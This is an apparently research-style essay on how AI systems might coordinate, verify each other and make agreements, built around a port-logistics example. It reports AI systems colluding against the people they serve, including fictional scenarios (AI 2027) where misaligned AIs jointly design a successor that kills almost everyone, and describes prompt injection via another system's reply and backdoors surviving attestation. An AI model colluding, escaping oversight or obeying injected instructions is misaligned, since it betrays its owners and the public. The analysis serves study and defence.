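| Generating a whole text | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
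| Generating text | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |
| One step of further training | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |

The third row comes from the company Attestable. Its system is about 20 times faster per token than the one in the first row, with a model more than twice the size. The two systems used different hardware and security levels, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but proofs may be getting fast enough for everyday use. Proving a step of further training still takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

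A provider can save computing time by proving only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the values computed during a run, then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. Because each check covers only one path, it could presumably miss cheating elsewhere in the network.

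Neither attestation nor a proof shows that the weights are any good. A model with a backdoor would pass both, because it is the model the port committed to. Even a proof that the port followed an agreed training method would not rule out a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger one can be planted by altering only the random numbers used in training. The planner would have to supply those numbers itself or get proof that they were random. The port could also feed false crane positions into an honest model and correctly prove that the model's forecast follows from them.

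### Instructions hidden in a reply

A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. A reply that should contain a forecast could therefore also contain an instruction for the planner to send its customer list to a certain address before booking any trucks. This attack is called prompt injection. Amazon feared it from web pages, but here the text arrives in another system's answer.

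The port may not have written the instruction. Its agent may have copied it from a note a customer attached to a cargo record, or a service that relays messages between the two systems may have added it. *KBF* (2026), which presents another test for resellers, cites a study that found malicious intermediaries of this kind. Attesting the port's agent wouldn't help, because the genuine agent could pass on a poisoned note without any fault in its software.

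The most reliable defence is to limit what a reply can cause. If the planner accepts only a date and a time, the worst outcome is a wrong date or time. For longer replies, a separate model with no access to accounts or tools could read the text and fill in a fixed form for the planner. The planner's permissions should also come only from its owner, never from the text it reads. If the owner hasn't allowed it to send out customer lists, software outside the model can stop it from doing so even when a reply has misled it.

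A more capable system will probably recognize more of these instructions, but an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in a thousand works and the attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Fixed forms, such as a date field, are also less practical for open-ended work, such as a forty-page legal opinion, so some of the answers that are hardest to check also leave the most room for hidden instructions.

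## Coordinating without exchanging messages

A planner that never reads messages from the port's agent can't be tricked by instructions hidden in them, and the two systems may still be able to coordinate their plans. In the night arrivals example, the planner and the port gain only if both switch to nights. If each switches because it expects the other to, without messages or an earlier agreement, they have coordinated tacitly.

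Tacit coordination is different from communication. If the port publishes its night rota and the planner reads it, the port has communicated, even though it addressed the rota to nobody in particular. Tacit coordination is also different from merely behaving alike. Two systems trained on similar text might both favour 2 a.m. out of habit, without considering each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) calls this habitual likeness "primary" monoculture. It uses "strategic" for cases where agents make their choices more similar or less similar because they gain by doing so. Habit helps when two systems need the same time slot but hurts when they need different berths.

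### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students to imagine that they had to meet a stranger in New York City without having agreed on a time or place. Any time and place would do, as long as the stranger chose the same ones. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling later told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that he had wanted to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating.

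Noon at Grand Central is a focal point, an option that each party picks because each expects the other to pick it. The pair would do just as well to meet at 3:40 p.m. on a street corner in Queens, but noon at Grand Central stands out, at least to people who know the city.

Two parties choosing at random among *n* equally good options match with probability 1/*n*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choice would succeed 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

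### How often people and models match

Ballestero and colleagues put 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a colour or a city, to 301 people and 16 language models. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, or for giving a different one.

| Share of pairs giving the same answer | No reward for matching | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
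|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Random choices would match 8.3% of the time for months, 3.8% for letters of the alphabet and far less for cities. So even different models match much more often than chance, and more often than people. Much of this is habit, since different models already agreed 36% of the time without a reward. But the reward changed their choices, raising the share of "1" answers to the number question from 5.8% to 78.8%.

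The models were much worse at choosing different answers. Copies of one model still agreed 27% of the time when agreeing meant losing the reward, which is more often than if they had chosen letters or months at random. Agreement between copies fell to 12% when Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. A planner that wants to avoid the berths another system will choose might therefore do better by using a random number generator than by thinking hard about which berth to pick.

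*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in smaller models. The researchers told each of 13 models that its partner was running the same model, then had the two copies play various single-round games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game. But several open-weight models came close to the worst possible outcome in games that reward players for choosing differently, because both copies kept making the same choice.

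More reasoning doesn't reliably help models coordinate. Aharon and colleagues gave models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where cultural cues mattered more. With more room to reason, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on a randomly ordered list. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked better, and they then matched or outperformed people. Systems from different makers have all learned about human culture, so it may be their best source of focal points.

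### When a wrong guess is expensive

Matching half the time is fine if a miss carries no penalty. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, in which misses were penalized. One player, Alice, sees whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall. She can signal to Bob for free by turning a light on or leaving it off, but they have never agreed on what the light means. Alternatively, she can spend 5 to remove the wall. The pair earns 10 if Bob names the right animal and loses 10 if he names the wrong one.

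Let *q* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he goes on to guess, signalling is worth

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

Removing the wall is guaranteed to be worth 5, so signalling is better only if *q* is above 75%. If the signal has no agreed meaning, *q* should be about a half, and signalling is worth nothing on average.

Pairs of models from different makers scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, took "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean a dog and called this the natural convention. Some models reasoned from alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog", but the German words "Hund" (dog) and "Katze" (cat) come in the opposite order. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always took the safe option. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

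Hayler and colleagues fixed this failure with a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. Every model they tested with it removed the wall. But the instruction also made models too cautious in other games, where they could have worked out a convention as they played. The companies that make the systems also have to agree on the instruction in advance, so this approach still depends on communication between the companies.

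### The argument from correlated choice

Focal points help when both parties want to match. It is harder to see how two systems could cooperate without messages if each would gain by letting the other down. Suppose the planner and a rival shipping line's system each decide whether to book only the berths they need (cooperate) or to reserve spare ones as well (defect). Their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

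| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner cooperates | 3 each | Planner 0, rival 5 |
| Planner defects | Planner 5, rival 0 | 1 each |

Whatever the rival does, the planner earns more by defecting. The same is true for the rival, so both defect and earn 1, although they could have had 3. Some decision theorists think sufficiently similar parties can avoid this. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

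1. The rival's system faces the same choice and reasons about it much as the planner does.
2. The planner's choice is therefore evidence about the rival's. Whichever option the planner picks, the rival picks the same one with probability *p*.
3. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected payoff, given that it picks that option.
4. The probability *p* is high enough that cooperating has the highest expected payoff.
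5. So the planner should cooperate.

The planner's expected payoff is 3*p* if it cooperates and 1 × *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* if it defects. Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the argument for *p* = 1 and called it superrationality. If two perfect reasoners are bound to reach the same answer, the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each, and both prefer 3. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends the idea to civilizations that can never make contact. If the universe is large enough to contain many civilizations, some of them may reason alike and could cooperate in this way.

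A record of similar behaviour isn't enough to establish the claim about *p*. Suppose each system cooperates 90% of the time, independently of the other. Their choices will match 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But the rival is 90% likely to cooperate even if the planner defects, so the planner expects a payoff of 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. The planner needs to know how much more likely the rival is to cooperate when the planner cooperates than when it defects.

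### The causal objection

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), argued that this dispute is a version of an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other is closed, and the predictor has put $1 million in it only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000, but people who take both nearly always find the closed box empty. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival's cooperation corresponds to the $1 million and the gain from defecting to the $1,000. Each player faces a Newcomb problem in which the other player's choice takes the place of the prediction.

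Lewis thought that defecting was rational. Causal decision theory supports this view, because it holds that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. The rival's system runs on another company's machines, and the planner's bookings won't change its decision. If the rival cooperates with some fixed probability *r*, the planner expects 3*r* from cooperating and 5*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*r* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *r*, whatever *r* is. On this view, the planner shouldn't cooperate just because doing so would be evidence that the rival will cooperate too.

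The barometer comparison is weak if the rival is an exact copy. Pushing the needle breaks its connection with the weather, but two copies of a deterministic program always give the same output for the same input. Leslie (1991) imagines a perfect double in another half of the universe. Throwing a stone here doesn't cause the double to throw one, but it guarantees that the double does. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is just as good as real causation for getting things done. If that's right, it makes no sense to hold *r* fixed, because *r* is 1 if the planner cooperates and 0 if it defects.

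Systems from different makers are not exact copies, though, and the reply gets weaker the less alike they are. Two systems might tend to agree only because they learned from similar text. The planner's choice could then be evidence of the rival's choice without guaranteeing it, much as the barometer's reading is evidence of rain.

Current models differ on this too. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar, as a percentage, the other player's decision-making was to their own. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they did, six models always defected at 0% similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The game paid 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for defecting alone, so if the models read the percentage as *p*, they should have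 switched at 75%.

GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level and tended to reason that the other player was a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated even when explicitly told that the similarity score came from dice rolls or coin tosses. An outside system could exploit a planner that behaves this way by showing it a meaningless score and then defecting.

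### Cooperation based on a measure of likeness

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the philosophical dispute by asking what the systems' designers should do. Each designer submits a policy that chooses whether to cooperate based on a single number, which measures how different the two policies are. Changing one policy also changes the number the other receives, so a designer's choice affects the other side through ordinary causation. In earlier work on program equilibrium, programs read each other's whole code, which a dominant system can't do with an outside system.

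In the simplest example, each designer sets a threshold for their policy. Each policy then receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each side. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. Each party earns 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. If both designers set a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so neither number can exceed 1, and both policies always cooperate and earn 3.

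If the planner's designer lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more often, the gap becomes 0.1 and the planner cooperates 80% of the time. But the rival also sees the gap and cooperates only 90% of the time. The planner's expected payoff is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9, which is less than before. Neither designer can gain by changing its threshold alone, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the set-up does not guarantee that the designers will reach the better one.

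Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks on a more complex version of the game. Networks that started from random settings almost always learned to defect. The researchers then pretrained networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents. When these networks trained against each other, they reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs. On average, they got a little over half of the gain available from full cooperation.

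All of this requires a measure of likeness that both sides can trust. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply it, or that the two sides might see that their policies came from the same code. A planner with only black-box access would have to rely on tests of behaviour, and a rival that defected only on the largest contract could pass all of them. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, found that the likeness of two models' internal representations predicted cooperation better than four other factors, including whether the models came from the same family. But measuring that likeness requires access to the internals of both models, and a dominant system doesn't have that access to an outside one.

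### When one party is far stronger

If both sides only want to make the same choice, a large difference in ability may not matter much. The planner could predict which night the port's system is likely to choose and choose the same one, so only one of them has to be good at prediction. Unequal payoffs are more of a problem. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that people coordinated well on options with conspicuous labels when the payoffs were equal, but often failed when the payoffs were even slightly unequal. A dominant system and a small outside system will rarely have exactly the same stakes.

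A difference in strength doesn't by itself undermine the argument from correlated choice. The two systems need to reach the same answer only about whether to cooperate, and they can do so even if they differ enormously in everything else, just as a pocket calculator and a supercomputer both get 56 for 7 × 8.

A difference in ability could still affect that answer. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to favour evidential reasoning more. If that trend continues, a dominant system might be inclined to cooperate while a weaker one defected. Kundu and colleagues also had models play with similarity scores calculated from their real answers to various tests. Scores based on moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73, where mutual defection gave 1 and mutual cooperation gave 2. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, where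 the models often disagreed, led to 1.02, meaning they defected almost every time. Disagreement about expert chemistry is weak evidence of whether two systems will cooperate, but these models treated it as a reason to defect, and a system far ahead of the others would disagree with them on many hard questions.

The dominant system may also need a much higher *p*. In general, cooperating is better when

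*p* > (*T* − *S*) / ((*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*))

where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. The original payoffs give 5/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Suppose the planner is so strong that it does nearly as well in a fight over berths as it does in peace, and mutual cooperation is worth 1.2 to it instead of 3. The threshold is then 5/5.2, or about 96%. If the planner gains nothing at all from mutual cooperation, no degree of likeness is enough.

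The most serious difficulty is probably that the planner may be able to predict the rival's choice before making its own. Its own choice would then tell it nothing new about the rival. Defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3 if the rival was going to cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival was going to defect. Even an evidential reasoner would defect, unless it had somehow bound itself beforehand, and a rival that foresaw this would have no reason to cooperate. Lack of access might help here, because a planner that can't read the rival's code is less likely to be certain what the rival will choose.

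A measure of likeness doesn't solve the problem of inequality. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best equilibrium gives both parties the same payoff, because a party that was getting less could copy the other's policy. But the proof only covers games in which the two parties are in the same position, and a small shipping line that copied the dominant planner's policy would still have only a few ships. Their more general theorem shows that unequal parties can also cooperate, given the right measure of likeness. However, it allows very lopsided outcomes, as long as each party gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which might be almost nothing for a weak system.

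Oesterheld's argument about distant civilizations gives a dominant system a different reason to cooperate, even with a party that can do nothing for it in return. If it treats weaker systems well, that is evidence that other systems which reason like it do the same, including some much stronger ones that could help it. The system is certain to give something up by helping, but what it gains depends on whether such systems exist and how closely their choices match its own, which nobody knows how to measure.

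## Making agreements that both systems will keep

Suppose the planner and the rival shipping line's system can talk, and both promise to book only the berths they need. Each would still earn 5 instead of 3 by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own. They need a credible commitment, which is a promise the other side has good reason to believe. A promise is credible if the party that made it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, or can no longer break it.

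Companies usually use contracts to make agreements binding. Suppose each shipping line leaves a deposit of 2.5 with a bank, which keeps the money if that line's system defects by reserving spare berths. Defecting against a cooperative rival then earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 earned by cooperating. Defecting against a rival that also defects earns 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is less than the 0 earned by cooperating. Each system therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

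This works only if the bank can detect the breach and keep the money. A dominant system that is powerful enough to ignore banks and courts can't use them to make its promises believable, so it may find it harder to commit than a weak system does. Researchers have looked for agreements that two AI systems could keep without an outside enforcer.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that chooses for it. Each program receives the other's code and then cooperates or defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player could do better by submitting a different one. The best-known example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* traces it to 1984.

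If both shipping lines submit this program, they cooperate and each earns 3. If the rival submits anything else, the planner's program defects, and the rival earns at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once.

The program is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, makes it defect. If two companies wrote their programs separately, the programs would almost certainly defect.

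*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) proposed a sturdier program, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. When two of these programs meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's, so they seem to be stuck. A result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out:

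1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a short enough proof of X, both programs will find it and cooperate, so X will be true. This much follows from reading their code.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a logical system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.
4. So there is a proof of X. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Two programs can cooperate by each searching for a proof that the other will cooperate. They have to search through long enough proofs for this to work, but they don't have to be written in the same way. A defector can't exploit them, because a sound logical system can't prove that a defector will cooperate. The weakness is that this method requires proving things about the other program, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn may be difficult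 or impossible if that program is a large neural network.

Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that run the other program instead of proving things about it. A simple one might cooperate unconditionally 5% of the time and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. The 5% prevents an endless loop. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after 19 simulations on average, one program cooperates unconditionally, and every program above it in the chain then cooperates too. A program that always defects scores 5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.2 against this one, compared with the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

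### What fails when the code is hidden

The planner has only black-box access to the rival's system, which causes a different problem for each program:

| Program | What it needs | What goes wrong with black-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The other side's full code | It has nothing to compare with its own code |
| Proof | Full code that is simple enough to reason about | It has nothing to base a proof on |
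| Simulation | A copy of the other program to run | It can only query whatever the other company puts behind its API |

Simulation comes closest to working. The planner could describe the berth decision to the rival's system through the API and see what it chooses, but that system could choose differently for a real booking.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a more general result. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. If both players can do this, the only outcomes of stable pairs of programs are the equilibria of the original game. For the planner and its rival, that means mutual defection. If the rival passes every test in March, the planner sees the same results whether or not the rival will reserve spare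 berths in December, so no program based on those tests can respond to the reservation.

Partial information about a partner can still help programs cooperate. In one set of experiments, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a list of programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. Some programs cooperated when the total probability of cooperative partners was high enough, and more informative lists led to more cooperation. However, a program that acts on probabilities can be wrong about its partner, so it loses the protection against defectors that a proof gives.

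Seeing the code isn't enough if the rival can show one program and run another. Program games avoid this by assuming that the submitted programs make the choices. In practice, hardware attestation could show which program is running, but the planner would also need to know that the program controls all the bookings. Otherwise, the rival's staff could reserve extra berths by phone.

Without revealing its weights, each system might write a short program just for this deal, publish it, and let it control the bookings. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when comments and revealing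 class names were removed, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled.

Accuracy of 88% could be enough to give the rival a reason to cooperate. Suppose the planner cooperates whenever it judges the rival's program to be cooperative, and misjudges both cooperative and defecting programs 12% of the time. A cooperative program would earn the rival an average of at least 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, while a defecting one would earn 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. The rival would do better to submit the cooperative program, unless it can write a defecting one that is unusually hard to recognize.

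Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other, and each agent could read the code its opponent had used in the previous round. Agents told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. But when the researchers simulated competition among many agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations could be stable, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A short program is also practical only for simple terms, such as a limit on berths.

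### Merging goals instead of trading

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading involves the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of these but adds agency costs, which arise because managers and employees have interests of their own. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AI systems could merge without lasting agency costs. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, used merging as the main example in a broader argument that AI systems will probably be able to coordinate much more cheaply than people can. The argument goes roughly as follows:

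1. A very capable AI system has goals that a utility function can describe. This function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the system prefers.
2. Two systems can agree on a weighted average of their utility functions.
3. They can build a new system to pursue this average, and each can check the new system during construction.
4. They can then give the new system all their resources and information. It has a single set of goals, so it has no internal conflicts to manage.
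5. Merging is therefore cheaper than trading, and systems that can merge will have an advantage over those that can't.

In 2008 Dai thought that a whole society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton in this way. The 2019 version concludes that if AI systems can avoid conflict by merging, they may not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on those laws for protection.

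The second step can be illustrated with three ways of running the port, each with a value for the planner and for the port's system:

| | Value to the planner | Value to the port | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% weight on the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Plan B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Plan C | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

A merged system with equal weights would pick plan B, and one that gave the planner 80% of the weight would pick plan A. So the two systems still have to bargain, but over the weights instead of the plans. They also have to agree on a scale, because if the port's system multiplied all its numbers by five, equal weights would favour plan C. Each side has a reason to exaggerate its numbers, and neither can inspect the other to check.

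The first step is also open to doubt. A neural network's weights don't contain a separate list of goals that someone could copy into another system. In a response to the scenario *AI 2027*, Gatlen argues that a model's values are bound up with its whole architecture, and guesses that even a superhuman system would probably need more than a year to extract its own values accurately. Dai replies that systems might only need to isolate the part of the network that evaluates outcomes, and that if most systems can't do this, the ones that can will outcompete them. This is possible, but nobody has merged the goals of two advanced AI systems, so there is no evidence of how much advantage merging would give.

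### A successor that both sides inspect

Dai's third step partly answers the objection that neither side can verify the other. The planner and its rival could agree on a design for a new system, build it in a place that both monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down. If both can inspect the new system, the planner doesn't have to read the rival's weights. Dai thought that checking a new system during construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing system is running.

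*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this idea in a fictional scenario written as a forecast. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligent AI system that does not have the goals its makers intended. The two countries agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose intended goal is for both nations to flourish. The two AI systems instead design it as a compromise between their own goals, and it eventually kills almost everyone. An agreement between two AI systems could therefore suit both of them and still be disastrous for the people they are supposed to serve.

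The replacement could be safe for both AI systems even if they don't trust each other. Suppose each side started with 100 equally powerful machines and has replaced 30 of them when one side breaks the deal. That side would have 70 machines against 130, because it would have to fight the other side's 100 and the 30 of its own that already run the new system. Either side can gain less by cheating as the replacement continues.

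A dominant system would be in a different position. If it had 300 machines and the other side had 100, then at 30% it would have 210 left against 190. In general, a side with *r* times as many machines as the other keeps a majority until the share it has replaced reaches

*f* = 1/2 − 1/(2*r*)

For *r* = 3 this is one third, and it never exceeds one half. The weaker side is still better off than at the start, when it faced 300 machines with 100. But it has to get through the first third of the process, and the calculation assumes that the new system will enforce the deal.

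Gatlen doubts that the weaker side could be sure that the successor is honest. If the stronger system does most of the design work, the weaker one may not understand the result well enough to find a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor. Suppose the weaker side values an honest successor at 30, a rigged one at 0, and staying independent at 20. It should then agree only if it thinks the successor is at least two-thirds likely to be honest.

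Gatlen also considers a lottery, which wouldn't require the systems to combine their values. In the example, a fight would give the stronger system a 40% chance of winning and the weaker one a 10% chance, with a 50% chance of destroying both. A lottery could instead give the stronger system an 80% chance of surviving and the weaker one a 20% chance. This doubles each side's chance of survival, but the loser then has a strong incentive to break the agreement, and there is no stronger party to enforce the result.

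A second fictional scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), covers the practical problems in more detail. Three AI systems agree to divide up outer space and design another Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories must make new chips that can run nothing else, which takes almost a year. Until enough are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Even at the end, the three systems aren't completely sure that their successor will honour the deal. The story shows how much physical control over hardware such a plan would need, though not whether the plan would work.

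### Exchanging a little at a time

Two systems that can't read each other's code or build a successor can still divide a large exchange into small rounds. Suppose the planner gives the port advance notice of each week's arrivals, and the port gives the planner that week's live crane data. Each delivery lowers the giver's payoff by 6 and raises the receiver's by 10, so if both are honest, each gains 4 per round.

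If the planner takes the crane data and gives nothing back, it saves 6. The port then ends the arrangement, so the planner loses 4 for each round that remained:

| Rounds remaining after this one | Saved by cheating now | Lost later | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | No |

A system gains by cheating when fewer than two rounds remain, and a known last round can keep the exchange from starting at all. If both systems know that round ten is the last, neither has a reason to give anything in it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in round nine, so both will cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

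An uncertain ending can prevent this. If the probability of another round is always *q*, the expected number of further rounds is *q*/(1 − *q*). Honesty pays when

4*q*/(1 − *q*) ≥ 6

so *q* must be at least 60%. The simulation programs rely on the same principle. As Cooper and colleagues explain, a simulated program can't tell how many steps come after it, so it never knows that it is making the last move.

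A dominant system may know better than its partner when their cooperation will end. If the planner is training its own model on the crane data and expects to stop needing the port after round six, then round six is its last round. The port may not find out until the planner cheats. If the port suspects such a plan, it may refuse to start cooperating.

Smaller rounds limit how much a cheated party can lose. If the sender gave up 0.6 with each delivery and the delivery was worth 1 to the recipient, the threshold would still be 60%, but a cheated party would lose only 0.6 before it could stop. However, some things are hard to divide this way. The port can send crane data a week at a time, but once it hands over a copy of its agent's weights, it can't take that copy back. Staged exchange also requires each side to recognize cheating quickly, which is easy if the data doesn't arrive and harder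 if it is subtly wrong.

### Is this a problem that needs solving?

Before two systems can keep an agreement, they have to settle on one. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any outcome the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. Readable code could therefore enforce a very unequal deal as firmly as a fair one, so the two systems need another way to choose between deals.

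Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that incompatible bargaining policies could lead to catastrophe even between superintelligent systems that do what their makers want. Suppose the planner offers the port 30% of the gains from a deal, and the port's system has a firm policy of rejecting anything below 40%. The policy may be sensible, since a system that accepts every offer is easy to exploit, but here it leaves both sides with nothing. If both sides had powerful weapons and were bargaining over territory instead of berths, the result could be a war that each would have given up a lot to avoid.

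Torges doesn't think greater intelligence would solve this. Several rules for dividing gains are reasonable, and each favours a different party, so the two systems would have to bargain over which rule to use. They might also start with different beliefs about whether a threat is a bluff. Torges cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. AI systems with different training could differ in the same way, although people's behaviour is only indirect evidence of this.

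Torges therefore wants developers to coordinate before they build such systems. Developers could make their systems' bargaining methods compatible or build one system together. They don't yet know which arrangement would favour them, so they may find it easier to agree now than their systems would later. Torges prefers a joint system in principle but thinks compatible ones would be easier to arrange.

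In Torges's simple model, a clear leader reduces the risk of bargaining failure because the others do best by adapting to what it has already chosen. A dominant system might therefore face fewer bargaining failures than two evenly matched systems, but mostly because the weaker side accepts its terms.

The researcher Matthew Barnett is much less worried, because he expects AI systems to get better at coordinating gradually and notes that today's systems can't merge. On this view, if people hand over control, they will do so long before AI systems can coordinate perfectly. Until then, law, compromise and trade should be enough. These tend to develop among parties with different goals and unequal power, because working within the law usually takes fewer resources than fighting, even for the strong. The legal system could survive even if some AI systems coordinate better with each other than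 with everyone else.

Barnett's view fits present disputes well. Amazon sued Perplexity, and Apple signed a contract for access to Gemini. The companies behind these systems have assets that a court can seize, and they can usually try again if a negotiation fails. Torges is concerned with cases where neither is true, such as a standoff between military powers.

The two views also depend on how fast AI progresses. Torges thinks developers might fix incompatible bargaining methods by trial and error, as each release reveals problems with the last, but only if progress is slow and continuous enough. Barnett expects gradual change, which would give people time to notice the harm and respond. If a system gained a decisive lead within months, there would be little time for trial and error or the courts to work.

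## Whether a dominant system would trade with, absorb or replace the others

Economists have long argued that even a system that is better than all the others at everything could gain by trading with them.

### The argument from comparative advantage

Suppose the dominant system can write either 10 proofs or 10 reports in an hour, and an outside system can write either 1 proof or 4 reports. The dominant system is faster at both, but it gives up one proof for every report it writes, while the outside system gives up only a quarter of a proof. Because it gives up less, the outside system has a comparative advantage in writing reports.

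Both systems gain if a report trades for between 0.25 and 1 proof. At half a proof per report, the dominant system can get 4 reports for 2 proofs. It would have had to give up 4 proofs to write them itself, so it saves 2. The outside system gets 2 proofs for an hour's work, when it could have written only 1 in that time. In 1817, David Ricardo made the same argument about countries. In his example, Portugal produced both wine and cloth with less labour than England and still gained by trading with it.

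For AI systems, the argument needs five premises:

1. Each system has limited computing time, so more of one product means less of another.
2. The systems differ in how much of one product they give up to make the other.
3. They produce more in total if each does more of the work for which it gives up less.
4. Finding, instructing and checking the other system costs less than the trade gains.
5. Neither system can do better by taking over the other's resources.

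If all five hold, both systems do best by trading. The first three are hard to dispute in this example, but the gain they produce is small. The hour of trade above creates 3 extra proofs, 2 for the dominant system and 1 for the outside one. If the dominant system spends 20 minutes explaining the task and checking the reports, the trade isn't worth making, because it could have written 3.3 proofs in that time. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* raises this objection about people trading with advanced AI, and adds that people would probably use valuable inputs less efficiently.

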